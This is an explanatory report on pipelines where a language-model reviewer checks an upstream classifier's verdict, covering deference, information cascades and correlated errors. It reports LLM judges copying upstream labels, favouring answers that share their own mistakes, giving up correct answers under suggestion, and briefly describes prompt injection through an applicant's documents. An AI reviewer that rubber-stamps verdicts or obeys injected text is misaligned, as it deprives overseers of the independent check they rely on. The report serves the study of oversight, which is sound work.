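# When AI reviewers inherit verdicts from upstream models

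## How one model comes to review another model's verdict

Many automated systems that decide whether something is acceptable use two models in sequence. The first gives a payment, post or security alert a score or label. The second, usually a large language model, receives the case with that score or label and is meant to check whether the first model was right. Security teams, social networks and AI companies all use such systems.

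The *upstream model* is whatever judges the case first, whether a neural network, a hand-written rule or a commercial tool. The *reviewer* is the model that judges it next, and a *verdict* is any score, label, alarm or conclusion that either gives about the case. The reviewer often sees the upstream verdict before forming its own, which can weaken the protection a second verdict should provide. Because a language model can write plausible reasons for almost any conclusion, its review can read much the same whether it examined the case carefully or just repeated the earlier verdict.

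### One case, from score to written reasons

Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, audited a pipeline that monitors Bitcoin transactions for criminal money. Its parts are typical enough to serve as an example. The first is a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into classes, in this case licit and illicit transactions. It learned from past transactions with known labels, and it gives each new transaction a *score* between 0 and 1, which is higher the more closely the transaction resembles the illicit examples. Somebody must then set a *threshold*, the score at which the system starts to treat a transaction as suspicious. This pipeline's rules count 0.70 and above as high, so a transaction that scores 0.83 is "high risk".

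Any threshold involves a tradeoff between missed crimes and false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 transactions are illicit, a classifier might flag 80 of them at a given threshold, a *sensitivity* (or *recall*) of 80 percent. It might also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest transactions, a *false positive rate* of 5 percent. Even at these rates, only 80 of the 575 flagged transactions, about one in seven, are illicit. A higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms but also miss some of the 80. The reviewer's job is to sort the illicit transactions from the false alarms among the 575.

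A language model produces text in response to the text it receives, called the *prompt*. In the Bitcoin pipeline, one component first gathers evidence about the transaction and its neighbours, and another retrieves passages from six regulatory documents. The reviewer's prompt contains the evidence, the passages, the score, and an instruction to match the verdict to a risk tier derived from the score. The reviewer returns its verdict with written reasons that cite the regulations. A further check can then cancel a flag that the cited passages do not support, and a separate rule flags the transaction anyway if a linked wallet scores 0.90 or more.

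Most of the evidence in this case is anonymous features, numbers with no indication of what they measure, so the score is the easiest part of the prompt to interpret.

A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context* and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first runs of the Bitcoin pipeline, nobody had set that limit, the server silently cut off prompts that were too long, and the reviewer appeared to do nothing. When Chaughule and colleagues reran 120 cases with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the reviewer returned a verdict every time. With a limit of 4,000, it returned no verdict in 70 percent of cases. The pipeline kept flagging transactions even without the reviewer's verdict, because the wallet rule could flag them on its own.

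The reviewer is an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores or classifies the output of another system. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the judge reads an output, compares it with a reference answer or a set of criteria, and gives a verdict. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), that verdict can be a number, a label, a ranking or a written *rationale*. Many LLM judges give the first verdict on a case. A judge becomes a reviewer when someone asks it to check an earlier verdict on the same case.

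### Where these pipelines run

Checking every post with a large reasoning model is often too slow and too expensive for a big platform, as Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. Small models therefore screen everything, and the large model reviews the grey areas, such as sarcasm or harassment that depends on cultural context.

OpenAI uses this approach in its own safeguards for biology and self-harm. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and a model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it against a detailed taxonomy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total computing power. However, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reasons directly from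 a written policy, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. A prompt can pass on a verdict even without a score if it tells the reviewer that a classifier selected the item.

In January 2025, Meta announced that language models had begun to give a second opinion on some content before enforcement, with the aim of reducing wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By the end of March, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. The second opinions alone cannot explain the improvement, because in the same months Meta also raised its thresholds, switched off automated systems that erred too often and required several layers of review before some removals. Meta also used language models to take posts out of human reviewers' queues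 when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule.

Since then the models have taken over more of the work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only if it consistently does better than current methods. By June language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says the models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. But some employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Comparing a model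 with human reviewers does not show how much of its verdict came from its own reading of the post and how much from an earlier classifier.

Security analysts face the problem of the 575 flags every day. Monitoring software raises an alert, and an analyst has to decide whether it is a *true positive*, which deserves further work, or a *false positive*, which the analyst can ignore. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) notes that most alerts from intrusion detection systems tend to be false. Google sells an agent that reviews alerts. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, it searches the logs, looks up suspicious files and addresses in threat databases and reconstructs which program started which. It returns "true positive" or "false positive", a confidence level and an explanation. If it initially rates an alert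 as low risk, it investigates no further. *Next '26* (deSouza, 2026) reports that the agent handled over 5 million alerts in a year and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains that the agent's verdict can also trigger later automated steps, in which case the agent is the upstream model for those steps.

Google's agent can at least collect evidence that the original alarm lacked. The research workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built can too, but it divides the work among separate calls to a language model. It starts from an alert that contains only the words "Suspicious behaviour". The first call chooses which logs to search, the second summarises the results, and the third gives a verdict from the summary alone. The third call can request another round of searching, but it never sees the logs, so it can't check the summary against them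 if the summary leans towards guilt.

In claim verification, the reviewer may receive a complete argument along with the verdict. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) describes a system in which a Planner lays out the steps, an Executor follows them to a provisional verdict, and a Verifier reads the Executor's explanation and verdict and either approves them or asks for a revision. In one example, a mining company claims that recycled water made up 55.82 percent of all its operational water use. The table's rows for all operations confirm this, showing 1,099,107 megalitres out of 1,968,929. The same table has separate rows for mining operations alone, and an Executor that used those by mistake would get about 75 percent and answer "refute". Its arithmetic would be correct and its explanation would support its verdict,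 so a Verifier that checked only those two things would approve the wrong answer.

Scores in this system depended heavily on which model reviewed which. On a set of claims from scientific publications, a small Llama model acting as Planner and Executor scored 0.46 out of 1. Adding the same model as Verifier gave a score of 0.45, while adding a different, larger model gave 0.65. The largest model in the study scored 0.71 with or without a Verifier. On one set of financial documents, the Verifier that had helped the small model lowered the largest model's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.71. An unchanged score is hard to interpret because the Verifier could have approved every verdict or introduced as many errors as it corrected.

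### What deference is, and what only looks like it

*Deference* is a change in the reviewer's verdict that the upstream verdict causes while the evidence stays the same. R(e, u) is the verdict a reviewer gives on evidence e after seeing upstream verdict u. The reviewer defers on a case if R(e, "high risk") differs from R(e, "low risk"). Since language models answer with some randomness, experimenters change only the upstream label and measure how much the rate of a given verdict changes over many runs. This report calls that a *label-flip test*.

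Researchers can also measure deference by giving the reviewer a false assurance. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the reviewer had to spot answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. Qwen2.5 14B caught 41 percent of these faults when it had no register of clauses to consult, but 7 percent when a false status line listed the old clause as still valid, which amounts to 34 points of deference. A Gemma model's rate on the same items went from 32 to 31 percent. The comparison rests on nine clauses, fewer than planned, so it is more useful as an example of the measurement than as evidence for a result.

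The definition is causal, so applying it requires knowing what the reviewer would have concluded had the label been different, which no single review can show. Meeting the definition also doesn't imply that the reviewer is at fault. Chaughule and colleagues point out that deferring to a fairly accurate detector "is not irrational when the features are unreadable".

Agreement does not show that a reviewer copied the upstream verdict, since the two models may both be right. A reviewer that upholds 95 of 100 alarms has an *overturn rate* of 5 percent, whether it investigated every alarm and found 95 of them sound or copied 95 labels. Chaughule and colleagues argue that removing the reviewer and measuring the change in accuracy does not show which happened either, because the test cannot distinguish a judge that agrees with a rule from one that copies the rule's input. Google Cloud's *Be one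 step ahead* explains that Google evaluates its triage agent partly by "verdict alignment" with human analysts who investigate the same alert. This is a sensible check on accuracy if the analysts are reliable, but alignment stays high when the wording of an alert misleads both analyst and agent.

A reviewer may reach the same wrong verdict as the upstream model without deferring to it. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a grader claimed to have found an error in every draft, including the correct ones, and another model had to accept or reject the claim. Models that simply deferred would have rejected almost no claims, but these models did reject claims, sometimes wrongly. In 176 of the 178 wrong rejections in the main experiment, the model had stated the intended reading correctly but decided by matching field names. Matching field names could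 also explain the wrong acceptances, which on their own would have looked like deference.

*Sycophancy* means siding with a user. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) identifies it by cases where a model answers correctly, then commits to a wrong answer after pushback. A review pipeline may have no user. The earlier verdict comes from a machine and is already in the prompt when the reviewer starts, so the reviewer has no first answer to abandon. The closer human parallel is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid.

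A reviewer can defer to an upstream model's verdict even when there is no attacker. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) defines *prompt injection* as instructions that reach a model through channels meant for data, such as a line in a job applicant's documents telling the model to recommend the applicant. In the Bitcoin pipeline, the designers put the score into the prompt and told the reviewer to act on it, so some of its deference is simply following instructions. But if the reviewer defers to the detector, an attacker who fools the detector also fools the reviewer.

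All of this matters because of what a second verdict is supposed to be worth. Take a reviewer that always follows the label. Anyone who knows the label u already knows the review r, and the probability that the transaction is illicit is the same after reading the review as before:

$$P(\text{illicit} \mid u, r) = P(\text{illicit} \mid u)$$

The file now contains a justification but no new information. Frequent disagreement with the upstream model would not by itself change that, since a reviewer that overturned labels at random would satisfy the same equation. To add information, the reviewer has to flag illicit transactions at a different rate from licit ones *among those with the same upstream score*. It can do this even if it relies partly on the score. Whether reviewers in real pipelines do this or only supply reasons is an empirical question that cannot be settled from their written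 reasons alone.

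## When following an upstream verdict is correct

Following the upstream verdict is often a reviewer's best choice. Suppose that half the cases in a queue are bad, that the upstream model judges 90 percent of them correctly, and that the reviewer, working from evidence it can barely interpret, would get 60 percent right alone. If their errors are unrelated, the upstream model is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 percent of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent. The upstream model is therefore right in six out of seven disagreements, so the reviewer should never overrule it. Always deferring raises the reviewer's accuracy from 60 to 90 percent. The reviewer in the Bitcoin pipeline, which worked with anonymous features, may well have been in this position.

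Whether the pipeline gains anything from such a review depends on how much the second verdict adds to the first.

### What a second flag is worth

In most real queues bad cases are rare. Suppose that 2 percent are bad, and that the upstream model flags 90 percent of the bad cases and 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 cases it flags 180 of the 200 bad ones and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so 27 percent of the flagged cases are bad. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

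$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

The next step is easier with odds, the probability that a case is bad divided by the probability that it is good. The odds start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A bad case is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely as a good one to get a flag, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18. The odds become 18 to 49, which is again a 27 percent probability that the case is bad.

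A second judge of the same quality then looks at the flagged cases without knowing about the flag, and its errors are independent of the first judge's. If it also flags a case, the odds are multiplied by 18 again, which makes them 324 to 49, and the probability that the case is bad rises to 87 percent. If it clears the case, the odds are multiplied by 0.10/0.95 instead, and the probability drops to 4 percent.

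*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule for a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. When the two rates are equal, acceptance doesn't change the odds. The rates are equal for a reviewer that copies flags, because it repeats all 180 correct flags and all 490 false ones. The probability that a flag is correct therefore stays at 27 percent. But a system that counts the copy as a second vote will still multiply the odds by 18 and report 87 percent. It will predict 13 good cases in every hundred that both models flagged, when there are actually 73. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) calls this kind of accidental reuse of earlier agents' information "data incest".

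Copying only some of the time still removes most of the value of a reviewer's agreement. A reviewer that copies half the flags and judges the other half independently will repeat 95 percent of the correct flags and 52.5 percent of the false ones. Its agreement raises the probability that a flagged case is bad from 27 to just 40 percent. Its disagreement is as informative as before, because it overturns a flag only when it has judged the case for itself. The cases it clears are still bad only 4 percent of the time, but it clears fewer cases.

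### Information cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose between two restaurants in turn, each seeing what the others before them chose. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person can infer that tip from the choice. It cancels out her own, so she goes by the 51 percent chance and picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

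*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an *informational cascade* as a situation in which it is optimal for someone to follow earlier decisions whatever their own information. This is different from the engineering use of "cascade" for a series of classifiers. One of the paper's examples is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the manuscript. The referee should lean towards rejection, and a third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further.

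Their simplest model shows why the third judge gives up. A case is equally likely to be good or bad, and each judge has private evidence that points to the truth with probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Judges see earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and they toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. The first judge flags the case, which reveals that judge's evidence. The second judge flags it too, either because the second judge's evidence agrees or because it disagrees and the coin came up that way. The probability of this second flag is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2 if the case is bad, and (1 − *p*) + *p*/2 = (2 − *p*)/2 if it is good. A third judge whose own evidence points to "good" multiplies the three pieces of evidence together:

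$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1+p}{2-p} \times \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1+p}{2-p}$$

The first and third judges' evidence cancels out. The remaining fraction is greater than 1 for any *p* above one half, so the third judge should flag the case despite having evidence against it. Everyone can work this out, so the fourth judge learns nothing from the third flag, and the same goes for every judge after that.

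The group loses all of the later judges' evidence. If each judge's evidence is right 70 percent of the time, the model's formula gives a 75 percent chance that the line settles on the right answer, however long it is. A majority vote among nine such judges, cast without seeing one another's verdicts, would be right 90 percent of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, calculate that seeing only earlier decisions always brings less than half the improvement of seeing everyone's evidence.

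The same problem can arise at the second step of a two-model pipeline. In the 1992 model, if the first judge is even slightly more accurate than the second, the second should defer at once. The group therefore does better if the least accurate judge goes first. The 2021 survey notes that, according to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. Pipelines that put a small classifier before a large model follow the same order, as long as the large model is the better judge. That isn't guaranteed, since OpenAI found that a well-trained classifier can outperform its policy-reading model.

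Language models herd when they can see earlier choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had populations of agents built on 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48, judging by title and lyrics. Some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, while others chose independently. In the version that also sorted songs by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. Most populations moved further from their independent judgments than people had in a similar earlier experiment, although models that scored higher on a general capability index moved less. Because songs have no correct verdict, the experiment measures influence rather than error.

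*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite trend with size. In chains of agents that decide on applications, models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected less than 0.1 percent of errors. The paper attributes this to cascades, but agents that all make the same mistakes would produce similar figures even if none could see another's verdict.

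### What is best for the reviewer and what is best for the pipeline

The reviewer from the start of this section is right 60 percent of the time alone. If it defers to the upstream model, its accuracy is 90 percent, but its verdict adds nothing. If it reports its own reading, its accuracy is 60 percent, but its disagreements show which cases deserve another look. The two models agree on 58 percent of cases, and the upstream model is right in 93 percent of those. They disagree on the other 42 percent, where the upstream model is right 86 percent of the time. Those disagreements contain 60 percent of the upstream model's errors, so a person who checked only them would have a chance to correct most of the mistakes. Choosing a reviewer by accuracy would therefore favor the one that defers, and training that rewards accuracy can teach a model to copy for the same reason.

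Each person who joins a herd makes the best choice available but leaves everyone who comes later worse off, an effect Banerjee calls a "herd externality". Banerjee also shows that a large group can do better if the first few people can't see one another's choices.

How much a reviewer should rely on the upstream verdict depends on its own evidence and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that, in the queue with 2 percent bad cases, missing a bad case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Flagging is then the better choice whenever the probability that a case is bad exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent. A reviewer as good as the upstream model should clear a flagged case if it finds nothing wrong, because the probability falls from 27 to 4 percent. For the weak reviewer, finding nothing wrong lowers the probability only to 20 percent, so it should let the flag stand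 whatever it finds, and its review of flagged cases never changes the outcome.

### Independence from the verdict and independence from its errors

The figure of 87 percent required two things of the second judge. It had not seen the flag, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first. The second condition is that the two judges have *conditionally independent errors*. If *u* is the upstream verdict, *s* the reviewer's and *y* the true answer, then

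$$P(u, s \mid y) = P(u \mid y) \times P(s \mid y)$$

The equation requires that, among cases with the same true answer, a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) similarly distinguishes "context independence", where the reviewer can't see the conversation that produced the work, from "model independence", where the reviewer is a different model. It adds that using a different model doesn't guarantee unrelated errors.

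Hiding an upstream verdict from a reviewer prevents copying but doesn't remove errors the two models share. *Verification Mirage* (2026) demonstrates this with questions about medical images. Six models each reviewed wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. The analysis controlled for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing to every model.

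Different models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

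Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They took the agreement between two models, subtracted what independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divided by the most that could remain:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Nine LLM judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41 percent.

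Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the errors of the two models in the 2 percent queue were as strongly correlated, the reviewer would repeat 58 percent of the false flags instead of 5 percent, and a case that both had flagged would be bad only 38 percent of the time instead of 87. That is about as poor as the result for the reviewer that copies half the flags, but this reviewer never sees the flags, so a label-flip test would find no deference. The correlation comes from a different task, so the 38 percent is an illustration, not a forecast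 for any real pipeline.

Choosing a less similar reviewer can help, but that reviewer may be less accurate. In the same study, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. The small models were right on only about 66 percent of the pairs, compared with 89 percent for the leading ones, and a panel that mixed the two groups was slightly less accurate than the three leading models from different companies.

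Adding more judges does little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Here it was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. However, differences in difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least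 one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote scored 84 percent, below the best single model's 90.5.

Researchers know less about why models fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' numerical estimates. It lists similar training text, peculiarities of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. A faulty answer key would make models look more alike than they are. In a pipeline, the models may also share faulty evidence. The security workflow described earlier has this weakness whichever model makes the final call, because that call reads only a summary of the logs. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) considers nine voters who normally err 20 percent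 of the time but err 90 percent of the time in the one case in ten where something misleads them all. Their unanimous verdicts are wrong 24 percent of the time, so under these assumptions a checker should start with the unanimous cases rather than the close votes.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that its own generator tends to make. The relevant error rate when testing a reviewer is therefore its error rate on the upstream model's actual mistakes.

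### Should a reviewer use everything it can see?

The final decision should take both the upstream verdict and the reviewer's into account. The upstream model may have picked up patterns that the reviewer can't read, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to ignore that evidence. But the pipeline can withhold the upstream verdict from the reviewer without losing it, because it has that verdict on record and can multiply the odds once the reviewer has given an independent one. If the reviewer combines the verdicts first and returns only "bad" or "good", nobody can recover what it found for itself.

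A reviewer that reported a probability could, in principle, see the flag and remain informative. Suppose the flag alone implies a 27 percent probability and the reviewer answers 87 percent. Dividing the reviewer's odds by the flag's odds gives about 18, which measures the strength of the reviewer's own evidence. Similarly, according to the 2021 survey, cascades don't form among people when their decisions respond to even small changes in private evidence.

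Following an upstream verdict works only if the reviewer combines it correctly with its own evidence, and current models don't. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models. They measured how likely each model was to give various answers, then showed it a suggested answer from a tool or a user. Bayes' rule would give the model's initial log-odds a weight of 1, but on arithmetic problems the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a model that began with odds of 9 to 1 for its own answer over the suggestion would treat them as about 2.4 to 1 before counting the suggestion. Suggestions were also more persuasive when they matched errors the model was already prone to, which are the errors a reviewer most needs to resist. In logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the suggestions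 they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

The objection has force when the upstream output shows the reviewer where to look. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can usefully check its own work, partly because conflicting answers from several attempts give it a specific discrepancy to investigate. It can then look up a source that the earlier attempts left out or redo a calculation. A pipeline could pass on this kind of pointer, such as the name of a suspicious file, without the upstream model's verdict on whether the file is malicious.

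When the reviewer makes the final decision and nobody counts its verdict as a second vote, it makes sense for it to use all the available information, including the upstream verdict, if it can weigh that information properly. Kawada and Kellis found that the same suggestions could improve weaker models' answers and worsen stronger models' answers. An instruction to follow the upstream score may therefore suit a team's current reviewer but do harm after the team switches to a better one.

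## Cascaded classifiers and errors passed down the chain

Engineers developed two basic designs for chaining classifiers long before anyone used language models as reviewers. In one, the first classifier selects which cases the second receives. In the other, the second classifier receives every case along with the first one's prediction. Most review pipelines combine the two, since the reviewer receives only the flagged cases, along with the flag or score. The older systems are simple enough to show how errors get through each design.

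### Cases that never reach the reviewer

The best-known *rejection cascade* is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001), which ran at 15 frames per second on a 700 MHz processor. It examines every small square window of an image, and almost none of these windows contains a face. The first stage compares the brightness of a few rectangles, because eyes are usually darker than the nose and cheeks. This stage takes about 60 processor instructions. It passes nearly all faces and 40 percent of other windows to the next stage, and permanently discards the rest. Later stages are slower and stricter. The detector has 38 stages and over 6,000 features, but it used an average of only ten features per window on a test set of 75 million windows.

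A window counts as a face only if it passes every stage. If stage *i* detects a share *d* of the faces that reach it and wrongly passes a share *f* of the other windows that reach it, the rates for the whole cascade are products:

$$D = \prod_{i} d_i \qquad F = \prod_{i} f_i$$

In a longer account of the detector, Viola and Jones give the example of ten stages that each detect 99 percent of faces and wrongly pass 30 percent of windows without faces. Together, the ten stages detect about 90 percent of faces (0.99 to the tenth power) and wrongly pass about six in a million windows without faces (0.3 to the tenth power).

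The rates can be multiplied only because each one is measured on the windows that passed all the earlier stages. Those windows are harder than average to classify, since a non-face that has passed three stages usually looks somewhat like a face. Suppose two stages each pass 30 percent of ordinary non-face windows, but the second passes 70 percent of those the first wrongly passed. Together they pass 21 percent of non-faces, while multiplying the two ordinary rates would give 9 percent. Viola and Jones therefore trained each new stage on the mistakes of the stages before it. In one experiment, the first stage was trained on 5,000 faces and 10,000 random non-face windows, and the second on the same faces and 5,000 windows that the first had wrongly passed. A general-purpose language model placed behind a classifier usually hasn't been trained on that classifier's mistakes.

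In a review pipeline, a case reaches the reviewer because an upstream model flagged it, so its arrival conveys that model's verdict. In the queue from the previous section, 2 percent of all cases are bad, but 27 percent of flagged cases are. A reviewer trained on past cases from the queue will learn to expect about 27 percent of them to be bad, even if the prompt never mentions the flag. In that case, a label-flip test would miss the influence because the prompt has no label to flip.

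That expected rate becomes wrong when someone changes the upstream threshold. If a stricter threshold flags 80 percent of bad cases and only 1 percent of good ones, 62 percent of the queue is bad. A reviewer still calibrated to 27 percent will clear too many cases.

The reviewer cannot catch the 20 bad cases, out of 200, that the upstream model never flagged. Because detection rates multiply, a second stage can only lower the number caught. A reviewer that recognises 90 percent of the bad cases it receives reduces that number from 180 to 162, but it also removes about 465 of the 490 false flags, provided its errors are unrelated to the upstream model's. The upstream model's misses are hard to count because they are scattered among 9,330 unflagged cases. A team that checked 1,000 of those at random would expect to find about two misses.

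The same thing happens when a model clears cases before a later check. Meta's language models do this for human reviewers' queues, and Google's triage agent does it for alerts that look low-risk at first.

### Predictions used as inputs

In the second design, every case reaches the later model, which must determine how much weight to give the earlier model's output. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) introduced a general method, now usually called *stacking*, in which a second-level model learns to make a better prediction from the predictions of one or more first-level models. If a first-level model tends to predict too high a value for a certain kind of case, the second-level model can learn to correct it.

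*Classifier chains* apply a similar idea to cases that can have several labels at once, such as a news article about both politics and sport. One classifier handles each label, and each receives the predictions of those before it. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) explains that an earlier prediction can make a later problem easier. For example, a linear classifier can't tell whether exactly one of two switches is on, but it can if it also receives an earlier classifier's prediction of whether at least one is on. More powerful classifiers gain less from the chain because they can learn the answer from the original data.

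The drawback is that a chain fixes each label before predicting the next. In one example with three yes-or-no labels, the most probable combination is no, yes, no, with a probability of 0.288. A chain that sets one label at a time assigns yes to the first label and ends with yes, no, yes, which has a probability of 0.268. Because the first label is already fixed, even accurate later classifiers cannot recover the more probable combination.

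Language-processing pipelines had the same weakness. A program might first work out the grammar of a sentence and then who did what to whom, with the second step accepting the single best answer from the first. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, instead drew samples from the possible answers at each step, ran them through the later steps and combined the results at the end. This improved performance on two language tasks, because a reading ranked a little below the best at an early step could still be chosen at the end. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* similarly reports that stacking worked best when the first-level models passed on their confidence as well as their predictions. Without that confidence, a reviewer that receives only the words "high risk" can't tell whether the score was 0.99 or 0.71.

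### How a model learns to over-trust

A model that learns from examples gives each input the weight it deserved in those examples. Suppose that good and bad cases are equally common, and that in the reviewer's training data the upstream verdict is right 98 percent of the time for both. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the verdict deserves a weight of

$$\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} \approx 3.9$$

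If the upstream model is right only 85 percent of the time in use, the weight should be

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.7$$

Suppose a case has independent evidence worth 2.5 against the upstream verdict, meaning the evidence is about twelve times as likely if the verdict is wrong as if it is right. The reviewer calculates 3.9 − 2.5 = 1.4 and upholds the verdict with 80 percent confidence. The correct sum is 1.7 − 2.5 = −0.8, which gives the verdict only a 32 percent chance of being right. The reviewer will make this mistake, despite reading the evidence correctly, whenever the evidence against the verdict is stronger than about 6 to 1 but weaker than 49 to 1.

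Such a gap often appears because both models learned from the same cases. The upstream model has partly memorised the answers, so its verdicts are more accurate in the reviewer's training data than they will be on new cases. Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2013) point out in *On the Problem of Error Propagation in Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* that classifier chains are an extreme case. Each classifier in a chain is trained with the true values of the earlier labels, but in use it receives predictions, some of them wrong. If each prediction has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the tenth classifier gets nine correct inputs only 63 percent of the time. The real figure is likely to be lower, since a classifier that receives a wrong input is more likely to make a mistake.

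Senge and colleagues tested how errors passed down a chain affect later classifiers. They trained chains in 500 random orders on three standard datasets and compared the classifier at each position with one that ignored the other labels. On two datasets the chain did worse from the start, and its disadvantage grew with each position. On the third it did better at early positions and worse at later ones. In a second experiment, with artificial data, they varied how strongly the labels depended on one another. When the dependence was strong, chaining helped with small and moderate numbers of labels, but not with more than 15. When labels are unrelated, chaining makes little difference because the classifiers learn to ignore the earlier labels. The risk is therefore greatest where the upstream prediction is most informative, and in a review pipeline it is very informative because both models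 answer the same question.

Wolpert's method already contained a remedy. It sets aside one training case, trains the first-level models on the rest, and records their predictions for the missing case alongside the correct answer. After doing this for every case, it trains the second-level model on the records. Engineers often instead divide the data into five or ten parts, called *folds*, and set aside one fold at a time. Either way, every upstream verdict in the reviewer's training data comes from a model that was not trained on that case. If memorisation caused the whole gap in the example, these *out-of-fold predictions* would be right about 85 percent of the time, and the reviewer would learn a weight of about 1.7.

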